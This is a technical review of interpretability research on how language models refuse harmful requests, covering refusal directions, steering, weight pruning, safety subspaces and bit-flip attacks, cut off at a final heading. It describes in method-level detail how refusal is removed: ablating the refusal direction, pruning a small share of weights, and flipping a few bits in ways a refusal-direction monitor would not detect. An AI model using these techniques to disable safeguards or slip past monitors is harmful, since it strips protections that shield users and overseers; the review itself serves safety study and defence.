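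Suppose an incomplete question produces a signal of 1.4 in a third direction. Removing either of the first two directions has no effect, but adding 1.5 along any of the three makes the model refuse any request. This matches Joad and colleagues' results, where directions were nearly interchangeable for causing refusal but far from interchangeable for removing it. If an instruction to refuse everything produces 0.4 in each of eight directions, the total is 3.2. Removing five of them leaves 1.2, and the model still refuses.

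Real networks don't add signals this neatly, and differences in method may explain some of the disagreement. For safety refusals, Wang and colleagues compared activations on harmful and harmless prompts, before the model replied. For the other kind of refusal, they compared finished replies, some refusing and some helpful. Directions from finished replies may capture how a refusal is worded rather than what leads to it, which could be one reason they gave poor control.

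The phrase "general contexts" is also broader than the experiment, which tested only one way of refusing a harmless request, obeying an instruction to refuse. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) had more success with two others, declining ambiguous questions and declining questions about things that don't exist. In Qwen3-4B, they found a direction that changed how often the model did each, and a third direction for harmful requests. Their pairs of questions shared a template and differed only in the part that should trigger the refusal. Directions from these pairs had larger effects than directions from unrelated datasets, so earlier estimates of the refusal direction may have included irrelevant differences between datasets.

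The three directions overlapped only slightly, with cosine similarities between 0.09 and 0.19 at the layers where they worked best, but changing one could still affect another kind of refusal. In one example, the model was unsure about a made-up film character. After the researchers weakened the safety direction, it confidently named an actress who doesn't exist. Weakening safety refusals may therefore also lead to more invented answers, although Itai and colleagues didn't measure how accurate the steered replies were overall.

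### Models that reason in writing first

Most of these experiments used models that start answering immediately. Reasoning models first write a chain of thought, often hundreds of words long, and whether they refuse can be determined at any point in that process.

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, tested whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer. For each of 1,946 prompts, they had four open models each write five chains of thought, then sampled five answers from each chain. If models decided before they began to reason, answers from different chains would vary no more than answers from the same chain. In all four models, fixing the chain made the answers considerably more consistent. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model that learned to reason about safety policies, it removed almost all the variation.

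The researchers examined 32 prompts per model for which the chain of thought clearly determined the outcome. In a small model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's outputs, the first sentence of the chain was often enough to determine it, whereas in GPT-OSS-20B the outcome developed gradually over the chain. Many safety studies use small models trained by imitation, and their results may not apply to models trained differently.

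Ablating a refusal direction increased harmful answers in all four reasoning models, but less reliably than in models without written reasoning. It also typically cut scores on harmless reasoning tests by 5% to 30% of their original value, a much larger drop than Arditi and colleagues found in ordinary chat models. Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that refusal is harder to separate from general ability in reasoning models.

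In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of steering from the effect of the text. They tested one model with eight billion weights on 100 harmful requests that it normally refused.

| Written reasoning | Steering during the final answer | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Original | No | 0% |
| Original | Yes | 39–43% |
| None | Yes | 70% |
| Rewritten under steering | Yes | 94% |
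| Rewritten under steering, then reused | No | 48% |

Steering overturned fewer than half of the refusals when the original reasoning stayed in place, but nearly all of them when the model could write new reasoning under steering. The new reasoning kept about half of its effect after the researchers turned steering off. The effects of a temporary change to activations can therefore outlast the change, because the text the model wrote stays in its context.

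Only the larger gaps in the table are convincing, because with 100 requests the sampling error is about ten points either way near the middle of the range. The steering figures are also peak values, and the effect varied with where in the network the researchers steered. The 70% figure is the hardest to interpret. Yang and colleagues take it as a sign that the original reasoning counteracts steering, but none of the six conditions they report leaves out both reasoning and steering. Removing the reasoning might have produced some of those answers by itself, since the model had learned to reason before it replied.

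Itai and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. They steered Qwen3-4B with its written reasoning on and off, and refusal changed in almost the same pattern, with correlations of 0.94 and 0.93. But their model wrote its reasoning under steering, as in the 94% condition above, where steering worked about as well as it does in ordinary chat models. High correlations also don't show that the changes were equally large. The two studies are compatible if written reasoning protects a model mainly when the reasoning is written without steering.

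### Steering for other purposes

The experiments so far set out to change refusal, but operators may steer a model for other reasons, such as making its tone more open or its formatting more consistent. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) tested whether this kind of steering affects safety. They built a vector for each trait by comparing activations on paired multiple-choice answers, one that displayed the trait and one that didn't. The traits included openness, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and self-awareness, and none was explicitly about refusal.

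They applied the vectors to six models from three families, with 3 to 32 billion weights, and tested 100 harmful requests in plain form and with two simple jailbreaks. A language model judged the replies and put incomprehensible ones in a separate category.

On plain requests, steering usually changed the attack success rate by less than 15 percentage points. Under the jailbreaks, some vectors raised it by more than 30 points, and changes across the whole study ranged from a fall of 50 points to a rise of 57. In one of the worst cases, Qwen2.5-14B answered 4% of plain harmful requests without steering, 42% when steered toward self-awareness, and 80% when a simple jailbreak was added to that steering. Because no vector raised success by more than 57 points, the jailbreak must have worked at least 23% of the time on this model without steering.

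It was hard to predict a trait's effect from its name. Steering toward sycophancy or openness generally made models easier to jailbreak, as one might guess, but steering toward cooperation with other AI systems or opposition to LGBTQ rights made them harder to jailbreak.

Li and colleagues found that the cosine similarity between each vector and the refusal direction predicted the change in attack success much better. In five of the six models, the correlation between the two was between −0.92 and −0.95. Attack success rose with vectors that pointed against the refusal direction and fell with vectors that pointed along it. The sixth and smallest model, Qwen2.5-3B, showed no clear relationship.

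The relationship was steepest in the largest model. According to the fitted line for Qwen2.5-32B, a vector with a cosine similarity of −0.1 adds

−193.4 × −0.1 ≈ 19 percentage points

to attack success per unit of steering strength, compared with a vector at right angles to refusal. For Llama-2 7B the figure is about 4 points. An overlap that looks negligible can thus matter a good deal in some models. These lines come from the jailbreak with the clearest effect, however, and the reported p-values imply only about nine vectors per model, so the exact slopes are uncertain.

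The same overlap affected how often the Qwen models refused harmless requests. A vector pointing against the refusal direction reduced these refusals, and one pointing along it sharply increased them. An operator who tracks only refusals of harmless requests could see the reduction as an improvement and miss the loss of safety.

### Removing the overlap

If overlap with the refusal direction causes the harm, taking it out of the steering vector should prevent the harm. Li and colleagues tried this. They left the model's own activations alone and applied the projection to each vector v before adding it:

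v′ = v − (r̂·v) r̂.

The new vector is the original with its component along the refusal direction removed. The table shows the average absolute change in attack success under one of the jailbreaks, across all traits and steering strengths.

| Model | Original vector | Refusal part removed | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.43 points | 1.40 points | 2% |
| Llama-2 7B | 2.82 | 2.13 | 24% |
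| Gemma 7B | 5.64 | 4.69 | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.45 | 11.18 | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 20.64 | 17.43 | 16% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 12.74 | 10.21 | 20% |

The effect on attack success shrank in every model, by 11% to 25% when averaged over all three kinds of request. This is evidence that the overlap causes some of the effect. But at least three quarters of the effect remained, which is surprising given how well the overlap predicts the harm.

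Part of the remainder may be noise. With 100 requests per test, chance alone could produce average changes of a point or two, and no edit to the vector would remove those. Noise of that size could matter for Llama-2 7B, but it can't explain 17 points in Qwen2.5-14B.

Li and colleagues offer two other explanations. First, a vector that overlaps with the known refusal direction may also overlap with other refusal directions like those Wollschläger and colleagues found. Removing the known overlap would leave the others in place, but measuring it would still give a good warning sign because the overlaps tend to occur together. Second, later layers may rebuild the removed component from what is left. In either case, a vector at right angles to the known refusal direction can't be presumed safe.

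Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Rogue Scalpel* that steering in a random direction also raised the rate of harmful answers, from 0% to between 2% and 27%. The later conference version gives a lower range of 1% to 13% and adds that steering with harmless, interpretable features from a sparse autoencoder had a comparable effect.

A single refusal direction can hardly explain this. In d dimensions, the cosine similarity between a random direction and any fixed one is typically around 1/√d. The residual stream of Qwen2.5-14B has 5,120 dimensions, so a random vector's component along the refusal direction is typically only about 1.4% of the vector's length. The harm must come largely from other directions that affect refusal, or from general disruption like that in the activation-noise experiments of Liu, Wu and colleagues, where refusal and ability declined together.

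Itai and colleagues, by contrast, found that random vectors had no effect on refusals in Qwen3-4B. Differences in models and steering strength could explain this, and an effect near the bottom of the 1% to 13% range would be hard to detect with their 128 harmful test requests. Random steering seems to be a real risk in some models, but the published figures don't establish how large it usually is.

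### What the experiments show about cause

These interventions are stronger evidence than a correlation. If removing a direction stops a model from refusing, and removing a random direction has much less effect, then the original direction must influence refusal in some way. If adding it also makes the model refuse harmless requests, that supports the same conclusion.

It is harder to show that the model relies on the refusal direction in ordinary use. Steering can push activations into states that no prompt would produce, and a network's behavior in those states may be weak evidence of how it normally works. The best evidence comes from a prompt test on a Qwen model with 1.8 billion weights. Arditi and colleagues found that a jailbreak prompt strongly suppressed the refusal direction, while random text of the same length did not. The model evidently uses the direction for at least some real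 inputs, though the test covered only one prompt and one small model.

A direction that controls a behavior may not represent the cause a researcher has in mind. For example, removing a representation of danger could stop refusals, just as removing a representation of refusal would. The direction that controls a behavior may also differ from the one that best detects it, and further training can change these directions.

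### Who can change activations

Nearly all of this research assumes that someone can read and alter a model's activations while it runs, which ordinary users of a hosted chatbot cannot do. Itai and colleagues therefore say that their method threatens only models with public weights.

Steering a model for a legitimate purpose can unintentionally weaken its safety behavior. *Steering Externalities* (2026) studied vectors built from harmless data to make models more compliant or to get answers in JSON. These vectors weakened refusal and made jailbreaks substantially more successful for attackers who could only send prompts. Steering made the models less likely to start refusing in the first few tokens of a response, and it moved the activations of harmful prompts closer to those of harmless ones. *Steering Externalities* recommends that operators test the steered version of a model against attacks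 before they deploy it, because results from the original version may no longer apply.

Steering usually changes thousands of activation values in a coordinated way, whereas an attacker who exploits faulty memory hardware changes a few stored bits. The existence of a refusal direction therefore doesn't show that a few bit flips could remove refusal. That depends on how the weights produce the direction, and on whether a small number of them contribute most of it.

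## Studies that try to locate safety in the weights

To find out how many weights refusal depends on, researchers rank a model's weights, neurons or layers by how much each contributes to refusal, remove the highest-ranked ones and test the model again. They often call the removed part a safety region, meaning the parameters said to carry safety behavior. Most of these studies find a small region whose removal weakens refusal, but they disagree about whether that region is a fixed part of the model or depends on the prompts used to find it.

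### How researchers score a weight

According to an overview in *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026), studies measure how important parts of a model are to safety through changes in the model's output, loss or internal activations, or by comparing aligned with unaligned models. The usual method for single weights is to estimate the effect of setting a weight to zero while the model is refusing a harmful request.

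Zeroing a weight w that multiplies an activation x removes the product w·x from its layer's output. A score called Wanda therefore multiplies the size of the weight by the typical size of that activation. A weight of 0.5 that multiplies activations of about 2 scores 1, while a weight of 3 that multiplies activations of about 0.1 scores 0.3. Another score, SNIP, estimates how much zeroing the weight would change the probability of the whole refusal, so it also accounts for later layers. Both scores come from work on pruning, in which researchers shrink a model by deleting the weights that matter least.

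A neuron computes one activation from many others, so it is a larger unit than a weight. *SafeSeek* (2026) describes two neuron scores. One compares how a neuron responds to harmful requests in a safety-trained model and in the base model it came from. The other identifies neurons that activate on harmful requests but not on harmless ones.

A weight can rank highly for safety simply because the model uses it to write any sentence. Refusing a request for help with fraud involves processing the request and composing a reply, which uses many of the same weights as answering a question about cooking. Researchers therefore make a second ranking from ordinary instructions and answers, and remove its top weights from the safety list. The remaining weights should matter mainly for refusal.

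### What happens when researchers remove the weights

In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) argued early on that refusal depends on a sparse set of weights. They tested the 7B and 13B chat versions of Llama-2. Removing fewer than 3% of the weights raised the attack success rate on 100 harmful requests from 0 to over 90%. Average accuracy on six ordinary tasks stayed above 50%, compared with 58% for the intact 7B model.

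That loss of accuracy could be larger than it looks. Three of the six tasks offer two answers and the other three usually offer four, so guessing would score about 37.5% on average. A fall from 58% to 50% would remove about two-fifths of the model's margin over guessing.

The same experiments show why the subtraction matters. When the researchers skipped it and removed the top-ranked safety weights, the 7B model stopped refusing, but its accuracy also fell to about 35%, no better than guessing. Because the removal damaged the model's general abilities, the loss of refusals is weak evidence of where safety is located.

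Wei and colleagues also split each weight matrix into components called ranks. Each rank responds to one input pattern and adds one pattern to the output. Removing about 2.5% of the ranks had a similar effect. One such edit raised attack success to 71% in normal use and to 97% when requests included adversarial text, while accuracy stayed at 58%. Compared with the 3% figure, this result is better evidence that refusal can disappear while measured ability remains.

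Parts of a model that reveal whether a request is harmful may still be poor targets for removing refusal. In Llama-2 7B, more than half of the attention heads each allowed a simple classifier to tell harmful from harmless instructions with over 95% accuracy. But for the same loss of ability, removing the most predictive heads weakened refusal less than removing the weights that Wei and colleagues had found by subtraction.

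Karamat and Chamon (2026), in *How Fragile Is On-Device Language Model Safety?*, reused the approach on Llama-2 7B and narrowed the target to 0.19% of the weights. With those weights removed, 53% of attacks succeeded, while accuracy on a short general test fell only from 52.2% to 51.6%. They had not yet compared this with removing the same number of weights chosen at random or only for their size, so it is unclear how much of the effect depends on which weights were selected. Both teams also graded replies by phrase matching.

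Studies of neurons also report that changing a small fraction of them affects safety behavior, though the size of the effect varies widely. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) summarizes a 2024 study in which intervening on about 5% of neurons restored 90% of safety behavior. In *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (2026), removing 0.1% of MLP activations lowered refusal rates in eight Llama and Qwen models from 78–93% to 2–58%. *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment* (2026), which studied seven models, reports that intervening on one neuron can be enough to bypass safety alignment.

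Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, took more care than most to rule out false positives. In ten models that accept both images and text, they compared each candidate neuron's effect with those of 300 control neurons. They also repeated the search after disabling the neurons already found, because other neurons can compensate for disabled ones. For harmful text, the search found 48 to 130 neurons per model, less than 0.01% of the total, and disabling them lowered refusals by 9 to 33 percentage points. Most refusals probably survived, since the same models refused at least 79% of harmful text requests in another of the study's tests. For harmful images, the search found at most nine neurons per model, and disabling them had no systematic effect.

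Researchers also disagree about which type of layer contains these neurons. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) notes that some studies find them in MLP layers and others in attention layers. Findings on depth are more consistent. In all three models that *Tripwire* (2026) covers, these neurons were concentrated in the middle and upper layers, though somewhat later in a Qwen model than in two Llama models.

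### Losing the refusal phrase without giving a harmful answer

Some neurons control how a refusal is worded more than whether the model complies. In *Perturbation Probing*, Liu, Li and Wu (2026) disabled 50 neurons in Qwen3-4B, or 0.014% of its MLP neurons, and tested it on 520 harmful requests. The form of the reply changed in 80% of cases, but only three replies complied, and all three contained disclaimers. In 57% of cases, a warning that the act was illegal or unethical replaced the stock refusal.

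A phrase matcher could easily count such warnings as successful attacks. In a smaller test, Liu, Li and Wu generated only the first 60 tokens of each reply, and the same edit appeared to turn 12 of 14 refusals into compliance. In so short a sample, a warning without the usual apology may look like compliance. This could explain much of the gap between 12 in 14 and 3 in 520.

*Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* shows a similar gap between the drop in refusals and the rise in useful answers to harmful requests. In its four Llama models, refusals fell by an average of 54 percentage points, but scores on StrongREJECT, which rates the content of replies, rose by an average of only 6%. In the four Qwen models, refusals fell by 67 points and the scores rose by 31%. Evidently, many of the replies that replaced refusals still gave no useful help, especially in Llama.

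The effect also depends on the model family. Liu, Li and Wu measured the gap between a model's tendency to refuse and its tendency to agree at the first word of its response. Disabling 50 neurons reduced this gap by 61% in Qwen3-4B and by 39% in a Llama and a Gemma 3 model, but had no effect in Gemma-2-9B.

### Freezing the weights during further training

If refusal depended only on a small set of weights, freezing them should preserve it while the rest of the model is fine-tuned. Wei and colleagues froze increasing shares of Llama-2 7B's weights, choosing those most important for safety, and fine-tuned the model on 10, 50 or 100 ordinary instruction examples. The table shows the attack success rate after fine-tuning.

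| Weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 9.6% | 52% | 92% | 94% |
| 28.8% | 38% | 91% | 94% |
| 48.1% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67.3% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Freezing weights clearly helped only after the shortest training. With 100 examples, the model answered 89% of harmful requests even though two-thirds of its weights were frozen. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new pathways around the old safety mechanism. Removing a set of weights can therefore destroy refusal even though freezing the same set doesn't preserve it.

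*Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026) cites two 2025 studies with the opposite result, in which freezing safety neurons or safety layers preserved refusal during fine-tuning. The amount of training may explain part of the disagreement, since it made a large difference in the table above.

### Weights that support harmful answers

In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) looked for the weights a model uses to write a harmful answer when it fails to refuse. They again excluded weights that matter for ordinary tasks. Removing 0.0005% to 0.001% of all weights, or roughly 40,000 to 80,000 in an eight-billion-weight model, sharply reduced harmful answers under several strong jailbreaks.

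Two controls make this finding more convincing than most pruning results. Removing the next-ranked weights did not reproduce the effect, and neither did removing random weights of similar size. The researchers also tried to remove factual knowledge in the same way but could not separate it from other abilities, so the method does not isolate every target.

The pruned models kept most of their general ability, with the largest drop in following instructions. They also refused more harmless requests, including some for financial advice. More frequent refusal can't explain the whole effect, because when the researchers also disabled refusal, the models often answered harmful requests with incoherent text.

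The pruned models could still recognize harmful requests and explain their risks, and removing the weights for refusal left the ability to write harmful answers intact. A model can therefore lose either refusal or the ability to write harmful answers and keep the other. Orgad and colleagues traced refusal to a short run of consecutive layers, while the weights for harmful answers were spread more widely.

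The separation seems to come largely from safety training. It was weaker in models before such training. Across checkpoints of one OLMo model, it extended beyond refusal only once preference optimization began. Fine-tuning on harmful examples largely restored the harmful answers, so pruning had left much of the underlying knowledge in place.

Changing the weights identified using one type of harm, such as malware, also reduced harmful answers of other types, such as hate speech. The sets of weights for different harms overlapped substantially with each other but hardly at all with the set for a trivia task. This is good evidence that harmful answers share a mechanism, but it doesn't show that refusal depends on an equally stable set of weights.

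### Whether different datasets lead to the same weights

Earlier studies had mostly checked that removing a region changed safety behavior and left other abilities alone. Li, Su and colleagues tested a further requirement, that a method should find the same region when given different collections of harmful requests. They applied four published methods to models from several families. For each of the three methods that select weights or neurons, they used ten datasets, one from the original work on that method and nine sampled from a single different source. The exception was a method called NLSR, for which all ten datasets came from the same collection.

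They measured overlap as intersection over union (IoU), the number of items that all the sets share divided by the number that appear in at least one set. Identical sets have an IoU of 1. Two sets of 100 weights that share 50 contain 150 different weights, so their IoU is 50/150, or about 0.33.

| Method | What it selects | IoU of ten sets | IoU after removing utility weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP | Single weights | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
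| Wanda | Single weights | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| SafeNeuron | Neurons | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| NLSR | Weights in a small add-on trained for safety | 0.39 and 0.45; 0.01 in a third model | 0.08 and 0.09; 0.001 in the third |
| SafeLayer | A run of consecutive layers | Not reproduced | Not reproduced |

SNIP and Wanda count as one method here because both come from the work of Wei and colleagues. Their ranges cover different models and cutoffs, from the top 1% to the top 9% of weights.

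SafeLayer works in two stages, and Li, Su and colleagues reproduced only the first. On all ten datasets, activations for harmful and harmless requests began to separate in about the same middle layers. The second stage is meant to find the exact boundaries by strengthening or weakening groups of layers and counting how many harmless requests that sound alarming the model then refuses. They could not reproduce the original counts, and three datasets gave them different boundaries. It is therefore fairly well established that activations separate in the middle layers, but not that a precise block of layers holds safety.

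Li, Su and colleagues conclude that current methods fail to find a stable region that is independent of the dataset. They add that a well-defined safety region may not exist.

### How low an overlap of 0.3 really is

By chance, the overlap would be close to zero. Two random sets, each containing 1% of the weights, would share 0.01% of all weights and together cover 1.99%, for an IoU of 0.01/1.99, or about 0.005. For ten random sets, the IoU would be about 10⁻¹⁹.

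Computing the IoU across ten sets at once, rather than two, also lowers the score mechanically. Suppose every set of 100 weights contains the same 50 weights plus 50 that appear in no other set. Any two sets have an IoU of 50/150, or 0.33, but all ten together have an IoU of 50/550, or 0.09, even though half of each set is shared in both cases.

The size of the core can be worked out within limits. If a share c of each set is common to all ten, and each leftover weight appears in m sets on average, then

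IoU = c / (c + 10(1 − c)/m).

For SNIP's top 1% of weights in Llama-2 7B, the IoU was 0.29. Since m must lie between 1 and 9, the core made up between 31% and 80% of each set, which is a lot of agreement for a method that selects only 1% of the weights.

Some of this agreement may have little to do with safety. Wanda multiplies each activation by the size of a weight, which doesn't depend on the dataset, so large weights tend to rank highly on any text. This probably helps explain why Wanda's overlap is so much higher than SNIP's.

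The drop after removing utility weights is more informative, because the IoU would not have changed if utility weights were spread evenly between the shared core and the rest. In the example with two sets of 100, halving both the 50 shared weights and the 100 unshared ones gives 25/75, still 0.33. But in Llama-2 7B, one such removal cut SNIP's IoU from 0.29 to 0.18. The weights that recur across datasets must therefore include a disproportionate share of those the model also uses for ordinary tasks. This supports the view of Li, Su and colleagues that safety and utility are entangled, although 0.18 is still far above chance.

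The overlap also depends on the choice of data. With SafeNeuron on Llama-3-8B, adding the last of the nine similar datasets reduced the overlap by 3.3%, while adding the dataset from the different source last reduced it by 23.7%. SafeNeuron's score from ten datasets is therefore closer to a comparison of two sources than to ten independent tests.

Liu, Li and Wu found a similar pattern on a much smaller scale. When they split their prompts at random, the two halves shared 47 of their top 50 neurons, an IoU of 0.89. Prompts about suicide shared only 33 of their top 50 with the general set (IoU 0.49), and measuring refusal by a different opening word reduced the overlap to about 15 (IoU 0.18). Sampling noise was evidently small, and most of the instability came from changing what counted as a harmful request or a refusal.

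The results support the conclusion that no current method identifies a safety region that doesn't depend on the dataset used, but such a region may still exist. Li, Su and colleagues note that a real region could have unclear boundaries, or that several sets of weights could serve the same function. A direct test would be to remove only the weights identified with all ten datasets and check whether the model still refuses harmful requests, but they compared only which weights were identified with each dataset.

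### Whether safety has directions of its own

Weights can also change together along a direction, as activations do. Some defenses assume that safety training changes the weights along a limited set of directions, called a safety subspace, that later training could be made to avoid. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, using five Llama and Qwen models with one to seven billion weights.

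In one study, researchers subtracted each base model's weights from those of its aligned version to find the directions in which alignment had changed the weights most. They then fine-tuned the aligned model on either mathematics problems or harmful examples, and kept only the part of the resulting weight change that lay along those directions. If the directions were specific to safety, they should have contained a much larger share of the change from harmful examples than of the change from mathematics.

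The next table, calculated from the researchers' published scores, shows how much of each effect survived when they kept a quarter of the directions. A language model graded harmfulness from 1 to 5. For comparison, the researchers also kept a random quarter of the directions.

| Model | Mathematics gain: top directions | Random | Added harmfulness: top directions | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | 35% | 13% | 39% | 24% |
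| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 43% | 21% | 46% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 27% | 18% | 35% | 12% |
| Llama-2 7B | 40% | 30% | 36% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0% | 14% | 32% | 17% |

Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the top directions amplify useful and harmful learning alike, and so reflect learning in general. The results for the two smallest models fit this conclusion well. In the three larger models, the top directions had a bigger advantage over random directions for harmfulness than for mathematics. But the mathematics figures for those models are based on differences of about one point in accuracy, which rounding and sampling error could easily produce, so we can't tell from the table whether the larger models are an exception.

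Their other experiments support the same conclusion. They fine-tuned models on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful examples, then removed the part of the weight change that lay along the top directions. This reduced harmfulness but also mathematical ability, and it had no clear advantage over removing random directions. The dominant directions of harmful fine-tuning also resembled those of mathematics fine-tuning more than those of alignment. This comparison is weaker evidence because both kinds of fine-tuning started from the same aligned model, which may partly explain the resemblance.

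In the last experiment, which compared activations, harmful and mathematical prompts largely shared the same dominant directions. A simple example shows how this can be true even though the refusal direction can switch refusal on and off. Suppose harmful prompts produce activations (x, 1) and harmless prompts produce (x, −1), where x varies between −100 and 100 in both groups. The dominant direction is the first coordinate for both groups, so their subspaces overlap almost completely. The second coordinate still separates them perfectly, and a later layer could use it to control refusal.

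Steering experiments show that certain directions strongly influence refusal in one fixed model. A defense that protects a safety subspace works only if those directions affect safety alone and stay in place as the model trains further. The steering experiments don't establish either condition, and the results from Ponkshe and colleagues are evidence against both, at least for the linear subspaces they tested.

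### What "located" can mean

A claim to have located safety in a model is strongest when removing the site changes the model's behavior, its ordinary abilities remain intact, and searches using other data find the same site. Much of the published evidence only partly meets the first condition because it measures behavior by phrase matching. Checking the second condition requires tests that can detect damage to those abilities, and multiple-choice accuracy can fail to show it.

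The third condition can mean that using different data leads to the same weights, or that weights found with one kind of data also affect behavior on another. For harmful answers, Orgad and colleagues have good evidence that the weights affect behavior on other kinds of data, and some evidence that different data lead to the same weights. For refusal, the lists of weights overlap far more than they would by chance, but not enough to identify which weights to protect.

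Attackers need to know less than defenders about where safety is located in the weights. A defender who guards one region of the weights to protect refusal needs to know that no change elsewhere will remove it. An attacker only has to find one set of weights that can be changed to remove refusal in one model, even if another dataset would have led to a different set.

Karamat and Chamon caution that finding a sparse set of weights does not by itself show that a model is vulnerable to bit flips. Their set in Llama-2 7B is 0.19% of the model, or about 13 million weights, whereas a practical hardware attack would need to succeed by flipping only a small number of bits.

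## Deliberate weight corruption, and whether it strikes the sites interpretability finds

An attacker who can choose which bits to flip needs to alter far fewer weights than the 13 million that Karamat and Chamon removed. Coalson and colleagues broke refusal in ten open chat models by flipping between 5 and 25 bits in each. They made the changes in software and assumed that an attacker could flip any bit, so the results are an upper limit on what faulty memory would allow. A separate hardware test covered five models.

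### Simulated corruption of ten models

The models came from five families and had between 1.5 and 70 billion weights. After the changes, they answered 80% to 98% of 159 harmful HarmBench requests, averaging 89.6%, according to a grader that judges content. Average accuracy on eight ordinary tasks fell by only 2.3 percentage points. An older style of bit-flip attack, run for comparison, lowered it by 15.5 points. Many of the replies after that attack just repeated a word or phrase, and the grader often counted these as harmful. Coalson and colleagues found a few such replies in their own results, so 89.6% may be slightly too high.

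Refusal broke down over several flips. In Llama-2 7B, the attack success rate rose from 1.3% in the intact model to 62.9% after ten flips and 86.8% after 25, while accuracy fell from 52.2% to 50.3%.

Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to break. Safety training seemed to matter somewhat more. The Vicuna models, which had only supervised fine-tuning, needed 5 to 20 bit flips, while the other families, which also had some form of preference training, needed 13 to 25. Coalson and colleagues attribute the gap to more thorough alignment. That is plausible, but the ranges overlap and the families also differ in their training data. A cleaner test would count the flips needed to break a single model at successive stages of its training.

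The researchers also flipped bits in one model at the positions they had found in another.

| Bits found in | Bits flipped in | What the two models share | Requests answered | With bits found in the target itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B before preference optimization | Finished Tulu 3 8B | Everything except the last training stage | 70.4% | 86.8% |
| Vicuna 7B v1.5 | Llama-2 7B | Architecture and pretraining | 49.1% | 86.8% |
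| Vicuna 7B v1.3 | Vicuna 7B v1.5 | Architecture | 19.5% | 90.6% |
| Qwen2 1.5B | Qwen2 7B | Training, but not architecture | 16.4% | 93.1% |

The last two success rates may reflect no transfer. Three of the intact models in the study answered 9.4% of the requests on average, and in the noise experiments of Liu, Wu and colleagues, an intact Qwen2-7B answered 29.7% of a larger HarmBench set. The effect therefore carried over only between models that shared most of their training. This agrees with Nguyen, Dras and Naseem's finding that refusal itself ended up in different parts of the same architecture after different training.

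### The refusal direction survives the corruption

Coalson and colleagues tested whether the flips erase the refusal direction. They computed the direction from an intact model, as Arditi and colleagues had done, and measured how closely the activations at the last token of each harmful prompt aligned with it. They repeated the measurement under three attacks, at every layer of Vicuna-13B. For Qwen2-7B, they plotted last-layer activations for 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests in two dimensions.

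| Change | Refusal direction on harmful requests, Vicuna-13B | Map of harmful and harmless requests, Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | Clearly present | Two separate clusters |
| Adversarial text added to the prompt | Weaker | Mixed together |
| Refusal direction removed | Absent at every layer | Most harmful requests close to harmless ones |
| Chosen bits flipped | Nearly as strong as in the intact model | Two separate clusters |

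The corrupted Vicuna-13B answered about 91% of harmful requests, although on average its activations pointed toward refusal almost as strongly as before. The few requests it still refused can't account for this. If the refusal signal had stayed at full strength in those requests and vanished from the rest, the average would have fallen to about a tenth of its normal value.

This counts against a simple match between the sites that weight corruption strikes and those that interpretability finds. The search for bits was designed only to get harmful answers from a model that still worked, and suppressing the refusal direction could have achieved that. In Vicuna-13B the attack evidently worked another way, so a monitor that checked only the strength of this direction would have detected little wrong.

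A toy model shows how the refusal direction can survive while refusal disappears. Suppose a model refuses whenever its signal for refusing is stronger than its signal for answering. A harmful request produces 1.4 for refusing and 1.0 for answering, so the model refuses. Removing the refusal direction cuts the refusal signal to 0, and the model answers. Raising the answering signal to 2.0 also makes the model answer, but leaves the refusal signal at 1.4. Coalson and colleagues suspect that the flips work similarly, by amplifying activations associated with responding. The flips could also have weakened the refusal direction's effect on the words the model writes, so that a signal of 1.4 counted as only 0.7.

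The measurement itself says a little about where an amplified signal could be. Cosine similarity divides by the length of the whole activation vector. A vector with 3 units along the refusal direction and 4 units elsewhere has length 5 and a similarity of 3/5 = 0.6. Add another 4 units at right angles to both, and the similarity drops to

3 / √(3² + 4² + 4²) ≈ 0.47,

even though the refusal part hasn't changed. Since the similarity stayed close to normal in Vicuna-13B, any added signal was probably small at the end of the prompt. It may have grown larger once the model started writing. Chua and colleagues extended the usual measurements to the tokens of the reply, and doing the same with a corrupted model would help to settle this. Adding the refusal direction back at high strength would help too. If refusals returned, the link from the direction to the reply would still be working.

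### Why a few flips rarely erase a direction

There is also a geometric reason to expect the mismatch. To remove a direction r̂ permanently from what a layer writes, researchers replace its weights W with

W′ = W − (W r̂) r̂ᵀ.

The change to the weight in row i and column j is the product of entry i of W r̂ and entry j of r̂. Both entries are nearly always nonzero, so almost every weight in the layer changes slightly. In the ten models, removing the refusal direction this way changed between 0.7 billion and 23.4 billion weights.

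One flipped bit changes one weight, which shifts one entry of the layer's output. If that output goes straight into a residual stream with 4,096 entries, the shift is like a random steering vector. Its cosine similarity with any given direction is typically only about 0.016, so the shift lies almost entirely outside that direction. Twenty-five flips can shift the stream along at most 25 of its 4,096 axes. Later layers may still convert the shift into a change in refusal, and a flip deeper inside an attention block affects the stream less directly. But bit flips make a few large changes, so they are poorly suited to subtracting a direction cleanly, which takes many small, coordinated ones.

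### How far the activation evidence goes

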